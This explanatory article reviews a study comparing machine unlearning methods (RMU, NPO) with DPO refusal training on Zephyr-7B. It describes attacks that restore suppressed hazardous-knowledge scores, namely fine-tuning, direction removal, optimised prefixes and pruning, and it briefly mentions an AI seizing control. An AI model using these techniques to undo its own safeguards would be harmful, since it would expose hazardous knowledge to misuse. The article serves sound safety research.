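# Jakub Łucki's comparison of machine unlearning with DPO safety training

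## Two ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach: unlearning and refusal training

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, a small part of which bears on how to make pathogens or break into computers. Developers who do not want a model to pass on such knowledge have mostly relied on refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) until it declines harmful requests. Machine unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove the chosen knowledge from the model by changing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Even someone who gets past an unlearned model's refusals should then be unable to obtain that knowledge from it.

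In 2024 Jakub Łucki and five co-authors asked whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or hides it, as refusal training does. They ran the same tests on two unlearning methods and one refusal method and concluded that existing unlearning mostly hides the knowledge (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*).

Łucki was then a master's student in data science at ETH Zurich. His co-authors, at ETH Zurich and Princeton, were Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang, Peter Henderson, Florian Tramèr and Javier Rando. They posted the paper on 26 September 2024. That November, ETH Zurich's SPY Lab, which studies the security and privacy of machine learning, announced that the paper had earned a spotlight and a talk at SoLaR, a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language modelling. Rando lists it as the best technical paper at the workshop, which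 had separate technical and sociotechnical tracks (*Call for Papers*, 2024). The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it in 2025.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

The comparison depends on a multiple-choice test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test together with RMU, one of the two unlearning methods that Łucki's group examined. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing questions on how to build weapons would have been dangerous, so the test covers knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Łucki and colleagues used 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four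 options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may not be able to combine facts into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never learned the material. It is much less secure for a model trained to score badly, which is why unlearning is disputed.

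Evaluators usually score a multiple-choice test such as WMDP by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the highest as its answer, so even a model that refuses every question or produces nonsense gets a score. A second multiple-choice test, MMLU, covers general knowledge across many school and university subjects. Researchers run it alongside WMDP to see how much a safeguard reduces the model's usefulness, since a model that has forgotten everything would also do badly on WMDP.

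Unlearning also requires a forget set, which is a collection of text whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. WMDP includes one of each for biology and for cybersecurity. The biology sets consist of filtered scientific articles. The cybersecurity sets are mostly pages scraped from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Łucki and colleagues say their quality is often doubtful.

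### Three training objectives

Each safeguard in the comparison is a method of further training defined by a loss function, a quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights.

The refusal method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. Łucki and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP texts, ten per article, until they had about 10,000 for each collection. For hazardous questions the preferred response was a refusal, drawn at random from a list of 80, and the rejected response was the correct answer. The loss is

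$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred response (the refusal) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the correct answer). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, answers question $x$ with response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how far the model may move away from the original, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples. The factor $1/\beta$ only rescales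 the result.

At the start both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and every example contributes $\log 2/\beta$ to the loss. The loss then falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the correct answer. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, a model that still computes the correct answer internally but outputs a refusal can bring the loss close to zero.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the first of the two unlearning methods, keeps the rejected half of DPO and drops the preferred half:

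$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the first term, $x$ and $y$ are a question and answer from the forget set, and the term shrinks as the answer becomes less likely relative to the original model. $\sigma$ and $\beta$ mean the same as in DPO. The second term is the ordinary training loss on questions and answers from the retain set, where $y$ should stay likely, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

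NPO is derived from gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step makes the unwanted text less probable. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and tends to ruin the model. NPO's forget term pushes in the same direction, but with a strength of $2\sigma(\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. This decline can be quite gradual. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Łucki and colleagues chose, the strength halves only once the answer is about 3.5 billion times less likely than before. In their pilot runs without the retain term, the model soon collapsed and did badly on general knowledge too, so they added the term.

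Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that it computes at each layer are its activations. RMU trains some of the lower layers with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

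$M_\theta(t)$ is the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is those of the original model. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and a random direction, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed, and $c$ scales it up. The squared double bars give a squared distance, and dividing the sum by $L_x$, the number of tokens in text $x$, averages that distance over the text. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a single large, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values, and $\alpha$ again sets the balance between the two. The formula contains no answers or refusals. The later layers, which depend on meaningful activations, receive noise whenever the topic is hazardous.

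### One question in three models

For example, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who study the internals of language models, asked Zephyr-7B how Thumb mode affects exploit development. Zephyr-7B is a small open model that Łucki's group also used, and Thumb mode is a compact instruction format on ARM processors, the kind in most phones. The model's answer began with a sensible explanation that Thumb mode is a 16-bit instruction set that saves space.

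A version of Zephyr-7B trained with DPO in the cybersecurity domain should respond with a stock refusal, such as "Regrettably, I can't fulfill that request." The refusal is fluent and clear to the user, but it doesn't show whether the explanation of Thumb mode is still available a few layers below the output.

The RMU version produced a few disconnected words, a stray "100 percent" and a run of blank lines. Arditi and Chughtai compared its activations on hazardous prompts with those of the original model. They found that the activations began to differ sharply at layer 8, where Li and colleagues had aimed the noise, and also jumped in size there. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and close to an on-off switch, because once the prompt contains a concept that the model treats as hazardous, the activations for every later token are distorted.

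If the Thumb question were multiple-choice, both altered models would ideally do no better than guessing. The score would look the same whether a model refused, produced gibberish or actually lacked the knowledge.

### What unlearning promised

Li and colleagues argued that refusal training is weak because adversarial prompts can bypass it, and that filtering hazardous text out of the training data is also insufficient because users can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. They proposed that companies that keep their weights private and serve the model over the internet unlearn hazardous knowledge just before serving it, even after a customer has fine-tuned it. The model would then have "higher inherent safety" because it would lack the hazardous knowledge even if someone jailbroke it. Approved virologists and security professionals could still use the unrestricted version. Li and colleagues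 also reported that neither adversarial attacks nor linear probes (simple classifiers that try to read information off the activations) recovered the knowledge their method had removed.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes using unlearning to guard against an AI system that might itself seize control, as well as against misuse by people. It suggests removing virology and most facts about the system's own situation. The argument depends on the information being hard to work out again from scratch. The information must also be gone from the weights, since a capable system might get around a method that only blocked access to it.

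Arditi explains the contrast by thinking of refusal as an implicit classifier in front of the model. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the model refuses. A jailbreak changes that classification and gives access to the capability, which is still intact. Unlearning, in this picture, interferes with the capability itself, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the classification. Arditi offered this as his own way of thinking and did not claim that the field uses the terms this way.

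This picture seems right as a statement of what unlearning is for, but particular methods may not fit it, and RMU is an awkward case. A mechanism that switches on at certain keywords and then floods the model with noise looks much like a classifier with an unusual form of refusal. RMU could still have damaged the underlying knowledge, and Arditi and Chughtai's experiment suggested that it partly does this and partly acts like refusal.

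### Two definitions of success

Unlearning began as an answer to privacy law. A person asks a company to delete their records, and the company wants a model that no longer reflects them without paying to train a new one. The natural standard is the model that the company would have had if it had never seen the records. Two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models, because training involves chance, so the standard has to be statistical: an auditor who receives one model should be unable to tell whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. In symbols,

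$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P\left(U(A(D), D, x) \in T\right)}{P\left(A(D \setminus x) \in T\right)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $D$ is the training data, $x$ the part to forget, $A$ the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $T$ any set of possible models. $P$ is a probability over the randomness of training and unlearning. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the closer the two kinds of model come to being indistinguishable.

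This test is severe when applied to the weights themselves, and a model with hidden knowledge would fail it. But hardly anyone can apply it to a large language model, because the comparison requires retraining from scratch. It also requires a list of the data to leave out, which is harder to compile for a model's knowledge of virology than for a person's records. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) makes a related argument, that unlearning is more limited when the aim is to control a capability than when it is to remove data.

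Researchers therefore tend to compare outputs, a weaker standard that Łucki and colleagues reject. Their example is ECO, a method that has excellent WMDP scores but doesn't change the language model. A separate detector checks the prompt for forbidden topics and, if it finds one, corrupts the input before the model processes it. The outputs can resemble those of a model that never learned the topic, even though all the knowledge is still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues regard ECO as a safety filter that uses noise instead of a refusal message.

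Under Łucki and his colleagues' definition, unlearning has failed if an attacker can restore significant accuracy on the hazardous questions, either without changing the model's weights or by training it further on data nearly unrelated to the hazardous knowledge.

The first condition covers black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, and some white-box tests, in which the tester can also read or alter activations. White-box access also includes the weights, and anyone who downloads an open model has it. If nobody has changed the weights and correct answers reappear across a thousand questions, the model almost certainly still had the knowledge, because a short string of text in front of every question could hardly have supplied the answers.

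Further training is harder to interpret because it can teach the model new information. A model that had never seen any virology would do better on virology questions after fine-tuning on virology papers, but this wouldn't show that it had the knowledge beforehand. Even a perfect unlearning method would therefore fail under a definition that allowed any training data. Restricting the data to nearly unrelated material avoids this problem. If a model answers questions about pathogens after training on general encyclopedia articles, the articles did not supply the answers. For this reason, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as well as on the forget and retain sets. They chose Wikipedia because it shares the least information with the target.

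The words "nearly" and "significant" leave some room for argument. The biology retain set still contains biology, and practice on multiple-choice questions may improve a model's exam technique as well as its access to old knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, which makes it hard to say what the model knew beforehand. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger deal with this problem by retraining a model on some of the facts it was supposed to lose, then asking about other facts that cannot be inferred from the first group.

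## What the side-by-side test found

Łucki and colleagues applied their definition to three versions of Zephyr-7B-beta, one protected with RMU, one with NPO and one with DPO. All three started from the same weights and were given the same tests on the same hazardous subjects, so differences in the results should mostly reflect the safeguards. However, the comparison isn't perfectly matched, and some of the mismatches affect how to interpret the results.

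### Three versions of one model

For RMU, Łucki's group used the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that the method's developers, Li and colleagues, had published. Li's group had trained it on biology and cybersecurity together, using plain text. They had found that RMU worked better when the retain set had little in common with the forget set, so they used general Wikipedia text as the retain set rather than the harmless biology and cybersecurity texts they had collected.

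Łucki's group trained the DPO and NPO versions itself, with a separate model for each subject. Half of the training examples were hazardous multiple-choice questions generated from the WMDP texts. A quarter were harmless questions from neighbouring fields. The remaining quarter, which helped keep the model useful, came from OpenAssistant, an open collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

As is usual with WMDP, the most probable option counted as the answer, so a model couldn't hide what it knew simply by refusing.

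### Five ways to look for hidden knowledge

Brief fine-tuning tests how quickly the knowledge returns. If a model regains from a handful of examples what it originally learned from an enormous collection of text, it probably never lost that knowledge. To run this test, the tester needs to be able to change the model's weights.

Direction removal treats the activations at a layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A safeguard may work by shifting these points in the same direction whenever a hazardous topic comes up. Łucki and colleagues estimated that shift and cancelled it while the model was running, to see whether the original processing was still intact. This method requires the ability to access and alter the activations, but it does not change the weights.

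Layer reading, or the logit lens, converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had stopped there. In the original Zephyr, the correct answers become readable at layer 19, well before the last layer. The test only requires reading the activations, and it shows whether a protected model still forms the correct answer partway through and suppresses it later.

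Optimised prefixes are strings of text, found by automated search, that go in front of a question. They test whether changing only the input can stop the safeguard from taking effect. The search uses the model's internals, but anyone who can type a prompt can use the finished string.

Pruning deletes a small set of weights on which the safeguard seems to depend. This was 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO. Łucki and colleagues write that fine-tuning is their only method that modifies weights, but pruning does too. The mistake makes little difference to the argument because deleting weights can hardly add new facts to a model.

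Other researchers have since used these tests. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) applied fine-tuning, direction removal and optimised prefixes to safeguards against toxic language in smaller models. The methods they compared included DPO, NPO and RMU.

### The biology results

The original Zephyr answers 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. Each safeguard brings the score down to between 27.9% and 29.9%, only a little above guessing. Łucki and colleagues report the accuracy after each test, but it is easier to compare the safeguards by recovery share, the part of the lost accuracy that a test brings back:

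$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the test} - \text{accuracy under protection}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under protection}} \times 100\%$$

After fine-tuning on five forget-set samples, for example, the RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%. The model had lost 34.5 points and regained 32.5 of them, a recovery share of about 94%. The recovery share was 51% for NPO and 81% for DPO. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in percent, with the recovery share in brackets.

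| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (protected model) | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set samples | 62.4 (94%) | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) |
| Direction removal | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Layer reading, best layer | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Optimised prefixes | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |

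RMU, the method designed for this benchmark, did worse than refusal training on four of the five tests. Direction removal restored all the performance RMU had taken away. Two months earlier, Arditi and Chughtai had tried a simpler version on the same checkpoint, cancelling one direction per subject throughout the model. They reported in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) that this recovered about 71% of the lost biology performance, which left open the possibility that RMU had really removed the rest. Łucki's group estimated a different direction for each layer and recovered the rest too.

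Layer reading gave the opposite result. It recovered almost nothing from the RMU model at any layer, in line with Li and colleagues' finding that probes on RMU's activations did little better than chance. It recovered the most from the DPO model, but the exact amount is unclear because Łucki and colleagues give an accuracy of 56% in their discussion of the results and 48.2% in the table. DPO ranks last with either figure, and the higher one would mean a recovery share of 77%.

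NPO held up better than DPO on all five tests, and no test recovered much more than half of the accuracy NPO had removed. A score near 50% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so NPO's three-point lead on the prefix test could easily be noise, but its ten-point leads on fine-tuning, layer reading and pruning are unlikely to be noise.

The direction-removal results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Łucki and colleagues also tried versions that didn't use the original model. One raised NPO to 49.4% and DPO to 47.8%, while another gave 42.2% and 56.1%. If each method is judged by the version that raised its score the most, NPO still comes out ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how the tester estimates the direction.

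### Ten harmless examples

Five forget-set samples are very few, but they come from the hazardous material, and Feng and colleagues have objected to tests that put new information into the model. The retain-set result is stronger evidence because those texts do not overlap with the forget set. After fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples, the RMU model scored 61.6%, the DPO model 57.0% and the NPO model 52.7%. They recovered 92%, 80% and 66% of their lost accuracy, respectively, while their general-knowledge scores fell by less than two points.

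The NPO model recovered more from ten harmless samples than from five hazardous ones. This is hard to explain if the model was mainly relearning the answers from its training examples. Łucki and colleagues report that all three models recovered fully with 1,000 retain-set samples, although that many biology texts or questions leave more room for real learning.

The test differed slightly between safeguards. The DPO and NPO models had already trained on questions from the biology retain set, while the RMU checkpoint had used Wikipedia text as its retain data, so harmless biology was new training material only for RMU. This may explain some of RMU's quick recovery, but it can't explain why direction removal, which involves no training, brought RMU back to its original score.

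Łucki and colleagues write in their introduction that removing directions or fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples "can completely undo unlearning". For RMU, this is true of direction removal and nearly true of fine-tuning on ten examples. It is false for NPO, which kept about a third of its loss after the ten examples and more than half after direction removal. The abstract limits the claim to RMU.

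*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) later called NPO highly vulnerable. It reports that fine-tuning an NPO version of the same Zephyr model on forget-set samples raised its biology accuracy from 26% to 51%, while a modified NPO stayed at 26% under the same conditions. NPO's score in Łucki's table is similar, at around 50%, but looks like resistance there because the alternatives are RMU and DPO.

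### What the safeguards cost

The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. RMU lowered the score to 57.1%, NPO to 52.1% and DPO to 49.7%. Although RMU lowered it the least, it was also the easiest safeguard to reverse.

Łucki and colleagues say that NPO damages general ability more, which is true compared with RMU. But on these biology figures, NPO did less damage than DPO and was more robust, so a developer choosing only between those two would have had no reason to prefer DPO.

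The damage also makes the recovery shares for NPO and DPO somewhat uncertain. A model that has lost six or eight points of general knowledge has probably also lost some ordinary biology, which a search for hidden knowledge wouldn't restore. Direction removal did further harm, lowering MMLU to 45.6% for NPO and 46.7% for DPO, while RMU stayed at 57.3%. If it also destroyed some of the hidden knowledge, the recovery shares of 45% and 62% are underestimates.

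### Cybersecurity

The original model scored only 42.6% on the cybersecurity questions, which left much less accuracy for a safeguard to remove or a test to restore. RMU lowered the score by 14.9 points, NPO by 9.9 and DPO by 9.1, compared with about 35 each in biology. Łucki and colleagues consider the cybersecurity results more volatile and base their main argument on biology.

| Test (cybersecurity accuracy, %) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
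|---|---|---|---|
| None (protected model) | 27.7 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set samples | 41.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Direction removal | 41.6 | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| Layer reading, best layer | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Optimised prefixes | 35.3 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Pruning | 41.8 | 33.1 | 33.6 |

RMU behaves much as it did in biology. Fine-tuning, direction removal and pruning each restore more than 90% of what it removed, while layer reading restores very little. NPO's advantage over DPO mostly disappears. The two are level after fine-tuning and nearly level with prefixes, and pruning has almost no effect on either.

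Direction removal damaged the NPO model so badly that its MMLU score dropped to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the 23.4% it scored afterward doesn't indicate a strong safeguard. When Łucki's group instead cancelled a direction at a single layer, the model kept its general knowledge and reached 35.0% on cybersecurity.

Different starting points also complicate the comparison. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that the rise in accuracy after fine-tuning is hard to interpret when methods start from different scores, and compares them at matched starting accuracy. This hardly matters in biology, where the three safeguards start within two points of one another, but they start further apart in cybersecurity. With prefixes, RMU ends up below DPO in cybersecurity, at 35.3% against 36.7%, but it has regained about half of the accuracy it lost, while DPO has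 regained only about a third. RMU therefore looks stronger if judged by the final score, and DPO if judged by how much of the safeguard survived.

### The chat template

Chat models such as Zephyr normally receive conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Łucki's group found that whether a safeguard worked at all could depend on whether the template was used. An early DPO version trained only with the template scored 28.7% on biology with the template and 46.8% without it. Another version, trained only without the template, scored 26.2% without it and 38.2% with it.

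For the final DPO and NPO models, the researchers applied the template to a random half of the training examples, which fixed the problem. Before this fix, a formatting change unrelated to biology was enough to bring back a good part of the DPO model's score. A developer who tested the model in only one format would have missed this.

The main results come from questions without the template. When Łucki and colleagues repeated the tests with it, the ranking changed in two places. RMU and DPO became about equally weak under fine-tuning, with accuracy at 60.3% and 60.7%, and NPO did slightly worse than DPO against prefixes, at 49.4% and 47.8%. The prefixes had erratic effects, and one string raised accuracy to 51.4% with the template but only 31.2% without it.

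After this change of format, RMU still collapses under direction removal and still resists layer reading, and NPO still clearly outperforms DPO on fine-tuning, layer reading and pruning. In the main biology table, RMU is weaker than DPO on four tests and NPO is stronger than DPO on all five, but some of those rankings are not stable.

### One small model

Łucki's group ran the full comparison on only one model, Zephyr, which is small for a language model at seven billion weights. They also ran a limited check on a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, using biology questions with slightly altered text, written to test whether RMU reacts to the surface form of words. On these questions, Zephyr's RMU version scored within 2.2 points of the original model, and the accuracy of Mixtral's RMU version improved by up to 29%. RMU's sensitivity to keywords is evidently not unique to Zephyr.

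*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a later and smaller study, repeats two of the tests on Llama-3-8B, without a DPO version. The fine-tuning data was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems even further from biology than the material Łucki's group used. Fine-tuning raised RMU's score from 28.1% to 69.5% and NPO's from 26.8% to 49.3%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. RMU therefore recovered 92% of its lost score and NPO 48%, close to the shares recovered with five forget-set samples on Zephyr.

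Direction removal recovered 57% of the loss for RMU and 64% for NPO, whereas on Zephyr it recovered more for RMU. The NPO model produced incoherent text whatever the input, so its score is hard to interpret. RMU's weakness under fine-tuning seems to carry over to another model, but NPO's resistance to direction removal may not.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests methods including DPO, NPO and RMU on a model with three billion weights. Each method brought accuracy on the forgotten facts to zero, but further fine-tuning substantially restored it. In most of the models, even harmless training data was enough. This supports the general finding that brief training undoes all three kinds of safeguard.

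### How far DPO stands in for safety training

The DPO and NPO models were trained on multiple-choice questions in the same format as WMDP. The RMU model was trained on articles and web pages, so its effect had to generalize to multiple-choice questions. The low starting scores of DPO and NPO may therefore partly reflect training to do badly on this kind of test, and they are weaker evidence of how either model would respond to an ordinary request.

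The difference continued in the fine-tuning test, where RMU was trained on plain text and DPO and NPO on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning in the evaluation's own format should have helped DPO and NPO recover. RMU still recovered more, so the mismatch doesn't explain its poor result. If anything, the mismatch makes NPO's resistance more impressive.

To make the comparison fair, Łucki and colleagues also limited DPO training to the hazardous subjects that the unlearning methods targeted. A commercial developer would train a model to refuse many other kinds of harmful request. Their DPO results therefore cover only one way of training refusal, on one small model, and the recovery shares are a poor guide to how much could be recovered from a fully safety-trained commercial model.

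The restriction didn't keep DPO's effects narrow, either. The version trained on biology scored 33.5% on the cybersecurity questions, almost the same as the version trained on cybersecurity, which scored 33.7%. Together with the large fall in MMLU score, this suggests that DPO taught the model something broader than refusing questions about pathogens, perhaps a general tendency to avoid correct answers in this format.

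The training data probably explains this. The rejected response to each hazardous question began with the letter of the correct option, so DPO made that letter less probable and a refusal more probable. The WMDP benchmark scores the model on those same letters. Ordinary refusal training, in which people ask for help in their own words and the model learns to decline, doesn't directly lower the letters' probabilities. A model trained that way might refuse every hazardous request and still score close to 64% on WMDP, because the probabilities of the four letters could keep their original order.

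## Does it follow that unlearning is no different from safety training?

The reasoning of Łucki and colleagues comes down to four steps:

1. Knowledge that returns without anyone reteaching it was never removed.
2. Hazardous knowledge returns in this way in the RMU and NPO models.
3. The same kinds of test bring it back in the DPO model.
4. Existing unlearning methods are therefore not different from safety training.

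Łucki and his coauthors state the last step of their argument in both a modest and a strong form. In the modest form, they write in the abstract that their findings on unlearning methods "question their advantages over safety training", and in the conclusion that the results challenge the belief that unlearning protects more robustly. This means only that nobody has shown unlearning to be harder to undo.

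Łucki and his co-authors go further in their discussion, under the heading "Existing unlearning methods are not different from safety training." They note that both methods depend on particular directions in the activations and on a small set of critical weights, and that both can be defeated by fine-tuning on unrelated data or by optimised prefixes. These shared weaknesses suggest that unlearning and refusal training hide knowledge by the same mechanism. That could be false even if the two are equally weak, since safeguards can be weak for different reasons.

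### What a returning answer proves

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer the model could not guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

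$$I\left(U(\theta);\, Y\right) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a tester gets correct answers out of the weights without having put them in, the mutual information was not zero. The first step of the argument is therefore true by definition, and the practical difficulty is to be sure that the test didn't supply the answers.

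Deeb and Roger's retraining test guards against this. They split the facts into five unrelated groups, retrained an unlearned model on four of them (628 facts) and asked it about the 157 facts in the fifth. On facts learned in the original training, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, for all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU.

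The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it isn't comparable with the recovery shares for Zephyr. If the original model scored 64%, a model guessing at random among four options would get 39% on this measure.

Their controls are reassuring, though, because they suggest that the test can come out negative, at least for facts a model learned in a brief round of fine-tuning. If the test found hidden knowledge in every model, it would prove nothing. For the controls, they made up random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the fifth group after retraining on the other four. When they taught a model the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35%.

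In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs via Benign Relearning*, Hu, Fu and colleagues further trained an unlearned model on a small amount of loosely related text, taken from public medical articles, and it then produced harmful information about bioweapons. Medical articles are closer to that subject than Wikipedia text is, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than direction removal, which adds no text.

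The definition is less reliable for showing that knowledge has been removed, because knowledge that doesn't return may still be in the model. Deeb and Roger point out that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass their test.

### Different ways of hiding knowledge

Fine-tuning can undo almost any shallow change, so its success is weak evidence of what the change was. Tests that interfere with one specific thing are more useful for checking whether RMU and DPO share a mechanism.

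Arditi and Chughtai's experiment from July 2024 was of this kind. Cancelling one direction per subject recovered 71% of the lost biology accuracy and about 45% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy. It also made the model fluent again, but not always correct. When asked for an influenza mutation that makes the virus resistant to a particular antiviral drug, the original Zephyr named one, the RMU version produced mostly blank lines, and the repaired version replied in good English that no such mutation was known.

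They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the noise, and a deep part that remains once the noise is gone. They suggested that the deep part remains because neurons that used to contribute to answers on hazardous topics now write noise into the activations instead, and cancelling that noise doesn't restore the neurons' old contribution. The researchers' preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

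When Łucki and colleagues cancelled a separate direction at each layer, they recovered almost everything in both subjects. Cancelling the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers RMU had trained, restored biology completely, and cancelling the one at layer 7 alone brought the score to 56.7%. Most of what had looked like deep loss seems to have been noise that cancelling a single direction did not remove.

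Full recovery required the original model, whose activations served as the reference. Using only the unlearned model, the researchers scored at most 54.6% on biology, about the same as Arditi and Chughtai. But the unlearned model must still have contained the rest of the knowledge, because cancelling the same few directions for every question can't supply the answers.

RMU therefore hides knowledge, but apparently differently from DPO. In the DPO and NPO models, cancelling the direction at any single layer raised biology accuracy to 38% at most, so the change must be spread over many layers. Layer reading also found many correct answers partway through the DPO model and almost none in the RMU model. Probably the DPO model still computes the answer and then suppresses it, while in the RMU model the noise enters before the later layers can compute it.

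The later study of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B tested the connection with refusal more directly. It looked for the direction in the activations that controls refusal of harmful requests in general, cancelled it, and checked whether the biology knowledge came back. In a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, cancelling the direction reduced the refusal rate from 98% to 0% without improving the WMDP score. The 95% confidence interval excludes a gain of more than 1.4 points.

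The knowledge could still be recovered. Fine-tuning the same ILU-RMU model on school mathematics raised its score from 34.0% to 57.8%, and cancelling a direction estimated from hazardous text raised it to 57.9%. Standard RMU recovered even more after the same fine-tuning. In the ILU-RMU model, at least, the mechanism behind refusal was not what hid the biology knowledge, which is the best evidence against the strong claim.

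This result also comes from only one of the six models. In standard RMU, cancelling the candidate direction only partly reduced refusals. Another version had stopped refusing most harmful requests before the test began, and the remaining three produced text too broken to interpret. The refusals in the ILU-RMU model presumably came from Llama's safety training, since the original Llama also refused 98% of the time. The study didn't include a version trained with DPO to refuse biology questions, which would have been the closest match to the comparison on Zephyr.

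### Correct letters and usable answers

In a small sample from the Llama study, when an intervention turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model's written reasoning supported the new answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the other cases, the text contradicted the chosen option, was unrelated to it or was incoherent. Much of this was due to the models rather than the recovery, because even on questions they had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases, respectively.

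Łucki and colleagues noticed something similar in Zephyr. The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy did not always let the RMU model hold a conversation. Other prefixes did, but the model's answers were then often wrong and overconfident.

This matters more for the modest claim than for the question of removal. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs explanations, so a model that can pick the right multiple-choice answer but can't explain it is less useful to them than its score suggests. But a high enough score is good evidence that the information is still in the weights, even if the accompanying text is poor.

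It isn't obvious how high a score must be to show that a model still has the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so a model could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing through exam technique alone. RMU's score after direction removal is far above 46%, but NPO's best score on the five main tests, 47.4%, barely exceeds it.

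### NPO's advantage and its price

The modest claim fits RMU well, since RMU was easier to undo than DPO on most tests, but it fits NPO badly, at least in biology. Łucki and colleagues write that "NPO shows signs of deep unlearning", which is hard to reconcile with their statement, in the same discussion, that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training.

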